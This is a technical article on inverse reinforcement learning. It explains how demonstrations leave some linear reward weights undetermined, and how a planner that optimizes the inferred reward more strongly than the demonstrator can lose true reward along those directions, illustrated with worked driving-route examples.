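# How stronger optimizers exploit reward weights that demonstrations leave undetermined

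## Background: inferring a linear reward and then optimizing it

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a goal from behavior. A program observes someone driving a car or choosing a route and estimates a reward, a numerical score under which that behavior makes sense. A planner can then look for the behavior that scores highest. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two main reasons for inferring a reward. Writing one by hand takes a lot of trial and error when several aims conflict, and a reward carries over to a changed environment better than a copied set of actions.

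A person's behavior reveals only the trade-offs they faced, so many different rewards fit it equally well. A planner that searches better than the person, or has more actions to choose from, can therefore score very high on the estimated reward and low on the real one.

### Decisions, features and weights

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in a partly random world. At each step the world is in some state (for example, the position of a car and of the traffic around it), someone picks an action, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in every state. The reward assigns a number to each state, and the value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t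 steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when the process never ends.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the goal is to find the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the behavior of a demonstrator, the person or policy being observed.

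Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A competent driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, but could not say exactly how much of one is worth giving up for another. So Abbeel and Ng described each state s by a list of k features, φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another or whether it is in the middle lane. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), so the weights w represent all of the driver's priorities. The demonstrator's actual weights, w*, define the true reward. The weights that a learner estimates from behavior, ŵ, define the inferred reward, which is a proxy for the true one.

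The linear form restricts less than it seems to, since with a separate feature for every pair of state and action any reward at all is linear. What it buys is a short formula for the value of a policy π. Write E for the average over all the runs that π might produce:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ]

V(π) = w · E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

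V(π) = w·μ(π)

The second line substitutes the weighted sum. The third moves w to the front, because the weights are the same at every step of every run. The expression left in the brackets is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. For example, in a three-step drive with γ = 0.9, a car is in the right lane at the first and third steps and has a collision at the second. The discounted totals are 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for the right lane and 0.9 for collisions. With weights of 0.3 and −0.7, the drive is worth 0.543 − 0.63 = −0.087.

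Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under any weights, even if they drive differently. If a driver flips a coin once, before setting off, to choose between two policies, the resulting feature expectations are halfway between those of the two. So the reachable set, meaning all the feature expectations that the available policies can attain, is convex, with no dents or holes. A planner that maximizes w·μ over this set ends up on its boundary, while a demonstrator of ordinary skill may well be inside it.

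### Two models of the demonstrator

To infer weights from behavior, a learner needs an assumption about how weights lead to behavior. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) makes the simplest one, that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. This requires w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every available policy π, where μ_E is the demonstrator's feature expectations. Each policy the demonstrator did not choose therefore rules out some weights.

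The compatible weights are all the weight vectors under which the demonstrations make sense, given a model of the demonstrator. There are many of them, and they always include the zero vector, because all policies tie when every weight is zero. Ng and Russell treated this abundance as the central difficulty and chose among the compatible weights with a heuristic that favors rewards that separate the observed policy as much as possible from the others. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

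Exact optimality also fits people badly. When a demonstrator makes mistakes, there may be no weights that make the behavior best except useless ones like zero, as Gammelli and colleagues point out. The common remedy is to let the demonstrator be noisily optimal, choosing good actions often and bad ones more rarely the worse they are:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and β is the temperature. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), a paper on teaching by demonstration, has the same form. As the temperature goes to zero the demonstrator always takes the best action, and as it grows without limit the choice becomes random. If one of two actions is better by 1, the demonstrator picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.25. (Many papers multiply by β instead of dividing, so their β is the inverse of this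 one.)

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this formula the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. The main axiom is that the odds between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. This is plausible for unrelated actions but fails when some are near-copies of each other. Pitis also includes a standard result that the reward such a chooser actually earns never falls as the noise decreases. A noisy demonstrator earns less than it could, even by its own weights, so optimizing harder can often produce a real gain.

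Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the noise to whole paths instead of single actions. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the total of each feature along the path. The formula needs no separate temperature because larger weights already mean sharper preferences. The method is called maximum entropy because, among all distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, this one has the most entropy and so adds no assumptions beyond those totals.

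The two kinds of noise can give the same route different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability at the first fork, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On held-out trips, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. Learning weights therefore made more difference than the choice between the two noise models.

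### The feature-matching bound

Abbeel and Ng found a way around the surplus of compatible weights, which was to stop asking for the right ones. They asked only for a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's. The difference in true value between the two is then

| w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E |

= | w*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E) |

≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first line has both true values in the form w·μ. The second factors out the weights that the two terms share. The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The length ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The last line applies the two assumptions, that the true weights have length at most 1 and that the feature expectations lie within ε of each other.

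This argument depends on w* only through its length, so the bound holds for every weight vector of length at most 1, including any that the learner never considered. A learner that matches the demonstrator can do at most ε worse or ε better.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. When the margin drops to ε, some blend of the collected policies is close enough to the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds, and that (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ) recorded runs are enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

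The algorithm uses the weights only as a means of matching feature expectations. In a simpler variant, each round's weights are the remaining gap, μ_E minus the closest blend so far. The last weight vector therefore describes what was still left to correct, which need not resemble the driver's priorities. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantees "only depend on (approximately) matching the feature expectations", and not on recovering the true reward. Similarly, the maximum entropy model's feature expectations equal the demonstrated ones at the best fit, so, as Ziebart and colleagues note, it performs as well as the demonstrator whatever the actual weights are.

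Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, objected that the bound depends on an unstated assumption about units. Their example has two features with equal true weights of √2/2, so the weight vector has length 1. Let the demonstrator's feature expectations be (0, 1) and the learner's (−ε, 1), a mismatch of only ε. Suppose the scale on which the demonstrator values the features differs from the learner's by factors λ₁ and λ₂. The learner's value, as a share of the demonstrator's, is then 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·ε. With ε = 0.1 and matching scales, the learner gets 90% of the demonstrator's value. If λ₁/λ₂ is 10, the learner gets nothing, and if it is 100, the learner loses nine times what the demonstrator gains.

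The algebra is correct, but it assumes a limit on the length of w*. In general, the bound is ‖w*‖₂·ε, and the length of w* depends on the units of the features. A designer who knows a rough upper limit for each weight can rescale the features so that the bound holds again, but this knowledge about the reward does not come from the demonstrations.

Neu and Szepesvári's experiments are weaker support than their example. In a small grid world with five features, they mixed the features with a random matrix. The average error of Abbeel and Ng's method rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while the error of their own preferred method stayed near zero. But the 0.047 average had a spread of 0.148. In addition, the error measured how far the learner's action probabilities were from the demonstrator's, and two policies with different action probabilities can still earn the same reward.

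### From matching to maximizing

A policy that matches the demonstrator is safe and also no better than the demonstrator. Often that is not what people want from an inferred reward. They want to hand ŵ to a planner, perhaps in a new setting, and let it find the policy with the highest ŵ·μ. A stronger optimizer is a learner that gets a higher inferred reward than the demonstrator, whether through better search, less noise, more actions or a longer horizon. Its true gain splits into two parts:

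w*·(μ − μ_E) = ŵ·(μ − μ_E) + (w* − ŵ)·(μ − μ_E)

The first part is the gain the planner calculates. The second is the error in the weights multiplied by how far the policy's feature expectations are from the demonstrator's. The second part is small when the policy stays close to the demonstrator, however wrong the weights are, which is the feature-matching bound again, but it can outweigh the first when the policy moves far away. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, −0.8) and the inferred ones are (0.6, 0.1), because the demonstrator never had occasion to change the second feature. A planner that raises the second feature by 3 calculates a gain of 0.3 but causes a loss of 2.4. The bound still applies to this policy, but with ε = 3, so it allows anything from a gain of 3 to a loss of 3.

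Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows how demonstrations can leave reward weights undetermined. In one two-minute simulator demonstration, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned policy matched this style closely. It never left the middle lane, and its collision feature value was 0.054, compared with the demonstrator's 0.060. Its reward weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and between −0.01 and −0.02 for driving off the road on either side. The demonstrator never used the left or right lane or drove off the road, so the recording provides no evidence about which is worst. This causes no problem while the middle lane is open. If it were closed, a planner using these lane weights alone would drive off the road rather than use an adjacent lane.

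A model with noise does not remove the problem. The maximum entropy fit matches the demonstrator only while it keeps its noise. If the temperature is lowered to zero with the same weights, the planner always picks the highest-scoring path, so its feature expectations generally move away from the demonstrated ones and the guarantee no longer holds. For this reason, results on beating the demonstrator carry extra conditions. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves a theorem for linear inferred rewards that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator, but it requires a condition on the error between the inferred reward and the true one, which matching did not need.

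An error in the weights is harmless if the planner never finds a policy that exploits it. The dangerous errors lie along an undetermined direction, a combination of weights that can change while the reward still explains the demonstrations equally well or almost equally well. Increasing the inferred reward may at first raise the true reward too, by removing the demonstrator's mistakes, and later lower it, a pattern known as a Goodhart effect. How much true reward a stronger optimizer can lose depends on which directions the demonstrations leave undetermined and how far the reachable set extends along them.

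## Finding the weights that the demonstrations leave undetermined

Which weights the demonstrations leave undetermined depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives the remaining ambiguity separately for optimal demonstrators and for two kinds of noisy ones. If the demonstrator is optimal, the compatible weights form a region with a definite boundary, and the task is to measure its width in each direction. A noisy demonstrator could have produced the recorded behavior with some probability under almost any weights, so the task is to find the directions in which that probability hardly changes.

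### An optimal demonstrator

If the demonstrator is optimal, each alternative j that it passed up gives one inequality, w·(μ_E − μ_j) ≥ 0, which restricts the weights to one side of a plane through zero. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, because multiplying a weight vector by a positive number doesn't change which inequalities it satisfies.

Suppose a driver can choose among three routes, each described by three features: progress, the average number of jolts, and the distance driven on the verge.

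| Route | Progress | Jolts | Verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Call the three weights p, j and v. Subtracting each rejected route from the chosen one gives two inequalities:

chosen over fast: −p − 1.5j + 0v ≥ 0

chosen over slow: 3p + 0.5j + 0v ≥ 0

Adding three times the second inequality to the first gives 8p ≥ 0, so the progress weight p cannot be negative. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice, so p can be set to 1. The first inequality then gives j ≤ −2/3 and the second gives j ≥ −6. To this driver, one jolt is as bad as losing between two thirds of a unit and six units of progress. The verge weight is multiplied by zero in both inequalities, so it can take any value, including a positive one.

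The driver's choice therefore determines the sign of the jolt weight and its size to within a factor of nine, but it does not constrain the verge weight. Both checks are routine in larger problems too. If the differences μ_E − μ_j are the rows of a matrix D, the weights can move any distance either way along any vector u with Du = 0 and remain compatible with the demonstrations. Standard linear algebra gives a basis for all such vectors. For any other combination of weights, two linear programs find its smallest and largest values among the compatible weights.

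Alternatives that resemble the chosen route narrow the range most. If the driver had also rejected a route with features (4.5, 0.3, 0), the lower limit for the jolt weight would rise from −6 to −2.5. Rejecting (4, 1, 0) would not narrow the range. That route is both slower and rougher than the chosen one, and the inequality it gives, j ≤ 2, already follows from the others.

Real problems have too many policies to compare one by one. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) restates a result from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that reduces the number of comparisons. If some policy beats the demonstrator's, then in at least one state it is also better to take a different action once and follow the demonstrator's policy afterward. It is therefore enough to check these single changes in each state. A grid of six cells with four moves each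 has 4⁶ = 4,096 fixed policies, but this check takes at most 18 inequalities. Brown and Niekum then use linear programming to remove the redundant ones.

A demonstration supplies these inequalities only for the states it visits, so its starting point matters. Brown and Niekum give an example with white and grey cells. One optimal demonstration shows that neither color has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equal. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the demonstrator has to go around a grey cell, would have constrained the weights as much as the full policy does.

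The volume of the cone can be a misleading measure of the ambiguity. If a demonstrator takes two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities together become an equation. The compatible weights then lie on a flat surface with no volume, even though they may still extend without limit along it. Brown and Niekum tested a method that picks demonstrations by shrinking an estimate of the volume, on 20 random grids with eight features. With ten million samples per estimate, it stopped after 8.5 state-action pairs on average, and the learned policy still chose wrongly in 19% of states. Covering every non-redundant inequality took 17.2 pairs and left errors in 0.7% of states. It is therefore safer to report the range of each combination of weights than one number for the whole cone.

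Every set of weights strictly inside the cone for the full policy makes the demonstrated policy the best one, so not knowing which set is correct is harmless while the environment stays the same. It matters once an optimizer has options that the demonstrator lacked.

### A noisy demonstrator

A noisy demonstrator sometimes takes the worse option, and how often it does so is evidence of how large some weights are. A driver who takes the fast route one time in four minds jolts less than one who takes it one time in a thousand. The route frequencies can therefore give an estimate of the jolt weight instead of only an interval. They don't help estimate the verge weight, because it doesn't affect the probability of any of the three routes.

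Even unlimited demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator that maximizes its reward plus β times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. The best policy for this goal has the same exponential form as the noisy choice rule in the background section, except that an action's value also accounts for noise and entropy in later steps. With n states and k actions, a reward table has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so even an observer who knows the policy exactly has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward. In the grid with six cells and four moves, the policy supplies 18 independent numbers for 24 rewards, leaving 6 degrees of freedom.

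Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can give each state any value V(s) at all and still find exactly one reward that fits the policy:

R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the last two terms contain the freedom. Each step adds back what the previous step subtracted, so on average every policy from the same start gets the same total bonus. For example, all routes between two towns have the same net climb, so how much a driver likes net climb doesn't affect which route they choose.

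A reward with only a few features usually has less freedom, because most of these changes are not weighted sums of the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to find the ones that are. They work with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and define the optimal value as

J(w) = max over π of [ w·μ(π) + β · entropy(π) ]

The method fits the weights by minimizing J(w) − w·μ̂_E, where μ̂_E is the average feature totals of the recorded routes. The gradient of J at w is μ(π_w), the feature expectations of the best noisy policy for those weights. At the minimum, these expectations therefore match the demonstrated averages, as in the maximum entropy model.

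The second derivative of J, a matrix H called the Hessian, measures how strongly the feature expectations respond to a change in the weights. If Hu = 0 for some direction u, moving the weights along u changes nothing about the behavior. Mathematicians call the set of all such directions the kernel of H. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the kernel contains every undetermined direction of this exact kind, and that it is the same at all weights. The reason lies in a formula for the curvature along u:

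uᵀHu = (1/β) · Σ_t E[ A_u(s_t, a_t)² ]

A_u is the amount by which an action raises the expected total of the feature combination u·φ above the policy's average in that state. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so u is in the kernel exactly when no action changes that expected total from the average. A noisy policy gives every action a nonzero probability whatever its weights, so the kernel does not depend on the weights.

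An analyst can therefore compute the kernel before collecting any demonstrations, by setting all the weights to zero and letting the policy act at random. But judging directions with small but positive curvature requires a fit, because their curvature changes with the weights.

The Hessian also decides which errors are small. With n demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main bound is, up to a logarithmic factor and a term that shrinks faster,

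(ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*) ≲ d/n

where d is a number that reflects how many features there are and how noisy their totals are. The left side squares the error in each direction and multiplies it by the curvature there. If the curvature along u is h, the error along u can be as large as about √(d/(nh)), which has no limit as h approaches zero. A fit can therefore satisfy the bound easily and still be far off in a flat direction. (If the assumed model is wrong, w* in this bound stands for the best-fitting weights, which may differ from the demonstrator's own.) Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, with a correct model and no chance in the environment, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. A cleverer fitting method will not make up for missing variation in the demonstrations.

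### Standard errors in the simplest case

The size of the errors is easy to derive when each action has a certain outcome, all routes start in the same state, the noise model is correct and β is known. The probability of a route then depends only on its feature totals f:

P(route) = exp( w·f / β ) / Z(w)

log P(route) = w·f / β − log Z(w)

∇ log P(route) = ( f − μ(w) ) / β

−∇² log P(route) = Σ / β²

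Cov(ŵ) ≈ ( n · Σ/β² )⁻¹ = β² Σ⁻¹ / n

In the first line, Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The third line differentiates with respect to the weights, using the fact that the slope of log Z is μ(w)/β, where μ(w) is the average of f. The fourth line differentiates again, using the fact that μ(w) changes with w at the rate Σ/β, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals. In the last line, the curvatures from n independent routes add up, and for large n the covariance of the maximum likelihood estimate is the inverse of the total. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's more general formula, H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n, gives the same result because H = Σ/β in this case.

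For a single feature, the standard error is thus β divided by the product of √n and the feature's standard deviation. With β = 1 and n = 100, a feature with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.1, while a feature with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a standard error of 2. If the second feature's estimated weight is −1, its true weight could easily be −4 or +2.

Even a standard error of 2 understates the uncertainty for rare events. A yes-or-no feature that occurs on one route in 400 has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and 100 recorded routes have a 78% chance of containing no case of it. If they contain none, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight goes to minus infinity, so the weight has no finite estimate.

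A flat direction can also exist when every feature varies a lot. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. With β = 1 and n = 100 again, the standard error is 0.07 along the direction that raises both weights equally, and 1 along the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The standard deviations of the individual features don't show this, so the check should use the eigenvectors of Σ, the independent directions along which the feature totals vary.

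Randomness in the environment makes the estimated weights less precise. Suppose the number of jolts has a standard deviation of 1, but unforeseeable potholes cause 99% of its variance. Only the remaining 1% reflects the driver's choices, so the curvature is 0.01 instead of 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general formula then gives a standard error of 10, a hundred times what the simple formula gives. A maximum likelihood fit would reduce it to 1. But they show that in a random environment, weights halfway between two candidates can fit worse than either, so standard search methods are no longer guaranteed to find the best fit.

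A more careful demonstrator does not always help either. Suppose two routes differ by one unit of a single feature whose true weight is 1. At β = 1, 100 choices give an estimate of the weight with a standard error of 0.23. At β = 0.25, the demonstrator makes far fewer mistakes and the standard error falls to 0.19. At β = 0.1, it errs about once in 22,000 choices, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.5. A hundred choices will then almost certainly contain no errors, so they show only that the weight is positive, the same one-sided inequality as in the optimal case.

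All this assumes that β is known. If β is unknown, the overall scale of the weights is undetermined too, because doubling both the weights and β leaves every probability unchanged.

### Where undetermined directions come from

Demonstrations can't determine the weight of a feature whose total is the same whatever the demonstrator chooses. If every route takes ten steps, a per-step penalty changes the reward of each route by the same amount, so its weight is undetermined. The same is true of net climb when all routes share a start and end, because the total is the same even though the climb varies from step to step.

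Other features vary only together. If every motorway charges a toll and no other road does, a driver's choices show how much they like or dislike toll motorways, but not how much of that is due to the toll. The demonstrations determine the sum of the two weights well, but they would need to include a free motorway to determine the difference.

The third cause is that the demonstrator lacked an option. In the example of the three routes, a barrier might have kept the driver off the verge. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that even unlimited perfect feedback from one environment constrains the weights only along differences in features that some pair of routes there can produce. Constraining the weights along other differences requires a different environment.

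The demonstrator may also not know about an option that exists. This case is harder because the analyst has to decide whether to count the option. Suppose there was a shortcut along the verge with features (7, 0.5, 1). If the driver knew of it and declined, the inequality is −2 − v ≥ 0, so the verge weight v is at most −2. If the driver had never heard of it, the driver's choice doesn't support that inequality, and an analyst who uses it ends up with a confident wrong answer about a weight that should have been left undetermined. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about the available choices were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

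In practice many directions are only nearly undetermined, and these often involve the weights on the features that matter most. Larian and colleagues ran experiments in small mazes with lava, where the true weights were −8 for stepping on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance to the goal and −0.05 for each step. The learner could infer little about the lava weight, the largest of the four, from judgments between randomly chosen pairs of routes, because the two routes rarely differed in lava contact. Demonstrations have a similar weakness. The more a competent person dislikes something, the less often it appears in the recording, so there is less evidence of how bad it is.

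### What fills the gaps

Fitting software returns a number for every weight, even if the demonstrations don't determine it. In that case, something other than the demonstrations sets the number.

The fitted value along an undetermined direction most often comes from regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps a fit stable. The likelihood is flat along that direction, so the penalty alone sets the value to zero. For the three routes, such a fit might return weights of (1, −2, 0), where the zero is the weight on the verge. The demonstrations don't show what the driver thinks of the verge, but a planner will treat the zero as indifference.

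In a Bayesian fit, the prior takes the place of the penalty. The posterior is then as wide as the prior along the undetermined direction, so the gap is visible to anyone who looks at the whole distribution instead of its peak. The less a feature varies, the closer the posterior mean of its weight stays to the prior mean. For example, the prior might be normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1, in the simplest case from above with β = 1 and n = 100. The posterior mean is then 99% of the way from the prior mean to the data's estimate for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of the way for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.05. For the verge, it stays at the prior mean.

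Brown and Niekum tried to narrow the posterior by assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. A standard Bayesian method treats all rewards under which the demonstration is optimal as equally likely, apart from the prior. Their variant favors rewards for which the demonstration would also be a good lesson. They reason that a teacher who wanted to show that black cells are better than orange ones would have picked a route that shows it. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this variant learned from fewer demonstrations than the standard method, but an algorithm had selected those demonstrations to be informative. If the demonstrator were just driving to work, the same assumption would lead the method to treat things the driver merely had no occasion to do as deliberate omissions.

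The remaining source is noise. If a program starts from random weights and improves them step by step in a deterministic environment, the steps have no component along an undetermined direction, so the starting values along that direction never change. The outcome can be worse in a random environment, where the recorded feature totals differ slightly from their expected values by chance. This difference gives the objective a small constant slope along the undetermined direction. The objective has no curvature there to counteract the slope, so the weight moves to whatever limit the program allows, with its sign set by chance. To prevent this, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remove the kernel directions from the weights before fitting. Linear programs have a similar problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a solver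 may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or on how it breaks ties.

Refitting the weights with the penalty centered elsewhere, for example at −5 for the verge, reveals most of these cases. If a weight moves to the new center and the fit stays equally good, its value came from the penalty.

### Demonstrators known to be imperfect

If a demonstrator is not optimal, the cone of compatible weights can exclude the true ones. Suppose the driver's true jolt weight is −0.5. The fast route is then worth 6 − 1 = 5 and the chosen route is worth 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, so the driver made a small mistake. The cone allows only jolt weights between −6 and −2/3, which excludes the true weight. A noise model is one remedy, but it assumes that mistakes follow a particular pattern.

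Kim and colleagues assume only that each demonstrator's total loss, the amount by which the behavior falls short of the best possible, is at most a number ε stated for that demonstrator. Every inequality then becomes w·(μ_E − μ_j) ≥ −ε. With ε = 0.25, the range for the jolt weight widens to between −6.5 and −0.5, which just includes the true weight. The weights compatible with several demonstrators are those that satisfy all of their inequalities, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

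An imperfect demonstrator can be more informative than a perfect one if it goes where others do not. Suppose a second driver takes a route along the verge with features (6, 0.5, 1), and we know that this route is at most 2 worse than the best one. Comparing it with the first driver's route gives 1 + v ≥ −2, so the verge weight v is at least −3. If the first driver's loss is still at most 0.25 with this route among the options, then −1 − v ≥ −0.25, so v is at most −0.75. The verge weight, which was previously unconstrained, must then be negative and lie between −3 and −0.75.

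An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), proved that imperfect demonstrators can greatly reduce the ambiguity when an optimal one is also present, but it did not cover rewards that are weighted sums of features. Kim and colleagues dropped the optimal demonstrator. They proved that the compatible set comes close to that of the unseen optimal policy if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small stated loss. The same result holds if each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit, which can happen even if all the demonstrators are poor.

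They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one portal. They scored policies with the inferred reward and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best one. Going from 1 demonstrator to 20 cut this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the average behavior and the average demonstrator misses most portals.

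The measure doesn't penalize a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and would get a perfect score of zero. Kim and colleagues avoid constant rewards by choosing, within the compatible set, the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a weak baseline policy. The improvement is therefore partly due to that choice. Their second experiment is more convincing on this point. They trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that need up to five different tools, using demonstrators who could each use only one tool. They measured how often the model rated a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one, a test on which a constant reward would get 50%. Their method scored 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while the maximum entropy method averaged 32%.

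The weak point of Kim and colleagues' guarantees is that ε must be a correct upper limit on each demonstrator's loss, and demonstrations alone do not supply one. When the limit is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous value and lowering it while watching performance on held-out data. A value that is too small can remove the true weights without warning, whereas one that is too large visibly leaves the set wide. For example, if someone sets ε = 0 for the driver whose true jolt weight is −0.5, recording the same choice more times will not bring that weight back into the set.

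## Judging what a stronger optimizer can gain from them

How much harm an undetermined weight can cause depends on how the demonstrator behaved and which policies the planner can use that the demonstrator could not.

### When undetermined weights can do harm

If the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the planner has the same policies available, better search gains nothing. By definition, no available policy beats the demonstrator under compatible weights. So for any compatible ŵ,

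ŵ·μ(π) ≤ ŵ·μ_E for every available policy π.

Under the inferred weights, another route can at most tie with the demonstrated one, but a tie can still be harmful. The driver in the previous section chose a route with 5 units of progress, 0.5 jolts and no driving on the verge, written (5, 0.5, 0), over a fast route (6, 2, 0) and a slow one (2, 0, 0). If the true weights are (1, −1, −2), the chosen route is worth 4.5 and the fast one 4. If the inferred jolt weight is −2/3, at the edge of the compatible range, both routes score 4.67, and a planner that happens to pick the fast one loses 0.5 in true reward.

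Weights away from the edge of the compatible set avoid this, because any policy that ties with the demonstrator under such weights ŵ also ties under the true weights w*. Suppose instead that a policy ties under ŵ but is worse under w*. The demonstrator's lead over that policy is linear in the weights, positive at w* and zero at ŵ, so a small step from ŵ directly away from w* makes it negative. But the weights after that step are still compatible, and the demonstrator's lead cannot be negative under compatible weights.

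A noisy demonstrator leaves room for real improvement, so a planner will depart from the demonstrated behavior. A direction u that is exactly undetermined still does no harm in the same environment. When each action has a certain outcome, the proof takes three lines:

P(route) under w + u = P(route) under w

exp( (w + u)·f / β ) / Z(w + u) = exp( w·f / β ) / Z(w)

u·f = β log( Z(w + u) / Z(w) )

The right side of the last line is the same for every route. Changing the weights along u therefore adds the same constant to every policy's value, so the best policy doesn't change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the same result for stochastic environments.

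A stronger optimizer can also lose true reward along directions that the demonstrations barely determine. Suppose a drive has 100 steps, and at each one the driver can raise or lower some feature by 1. The true weight is −0.05 and β = 1, so the driver chooses almost at random, and the total averages −5 with a standard deviation of 10. Four recorded drives give an estimate of the weight with a standard error of 0.05, so the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in six. When it does, a planner without noise raises the feature at every step, which the driver could also do but did only about half the time. The total goes from −5 to 100, and the true reward falls by 5.25.

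New policies make even the exactly undetermined directions dangerous. Let Δ = μ(π) − μ_E be the change in feature expectations that a new policy brings. If the weights w* + t·u fit the demonstrations equally well for every number t, then the predicted gain is

(w* + t·u)·Δ = w*·Δ + t·(u·Δ).

The choice of t affects the predicted gain only if u·Δ is nonzero. In that case, for any gain or loss, however large, some equally good fit predicts it.

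A planner with a full map may find such policies on routes the driver never knew, and an extra action may let a planner cross a barrier. The other undetermined weights from the previous section can also start to matter, the per-step penalty once the planner can drive for longer and the toll once some motorways are free.

### Two routes that only the planner finds

Suppose a fit to the driver's choices gives ŵ = (1, −1, 0), where the zero for the verge comes from a penalty on large weights. The planner then finds two routes that the driver did not have. One runs along the verge, with features (5.8, 0.5, 4), and the other is smoother, with features (5.4, 0.4, 0).

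The verge route changes the features by (0.8, 0, 4). Its predicted gain is 0.8, but its true gain is 0.8 − 8 = −7.2. The smoother route changes them by (0.4, −0.1, 0) and gains 0.5 under both the inferred and the true weights. With the progress weight set to 1, its gain is at least about 0.47 under all compatible weights, because the jolt weight lies between −6 and −2/3. Both routes are new, but only the verge route depends on a weight that the driver's choices left free. The planner picks the verge route because its predicted gain is higher.

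A zero weight offers no protection, though it might look like a cautious default. With that weight, the planner accepts any amount of verge driving in exchange for any progress. A verge route with 5.01 units of progress would beat the driver's route on the inferred reward, but its true gain would be −7.99.

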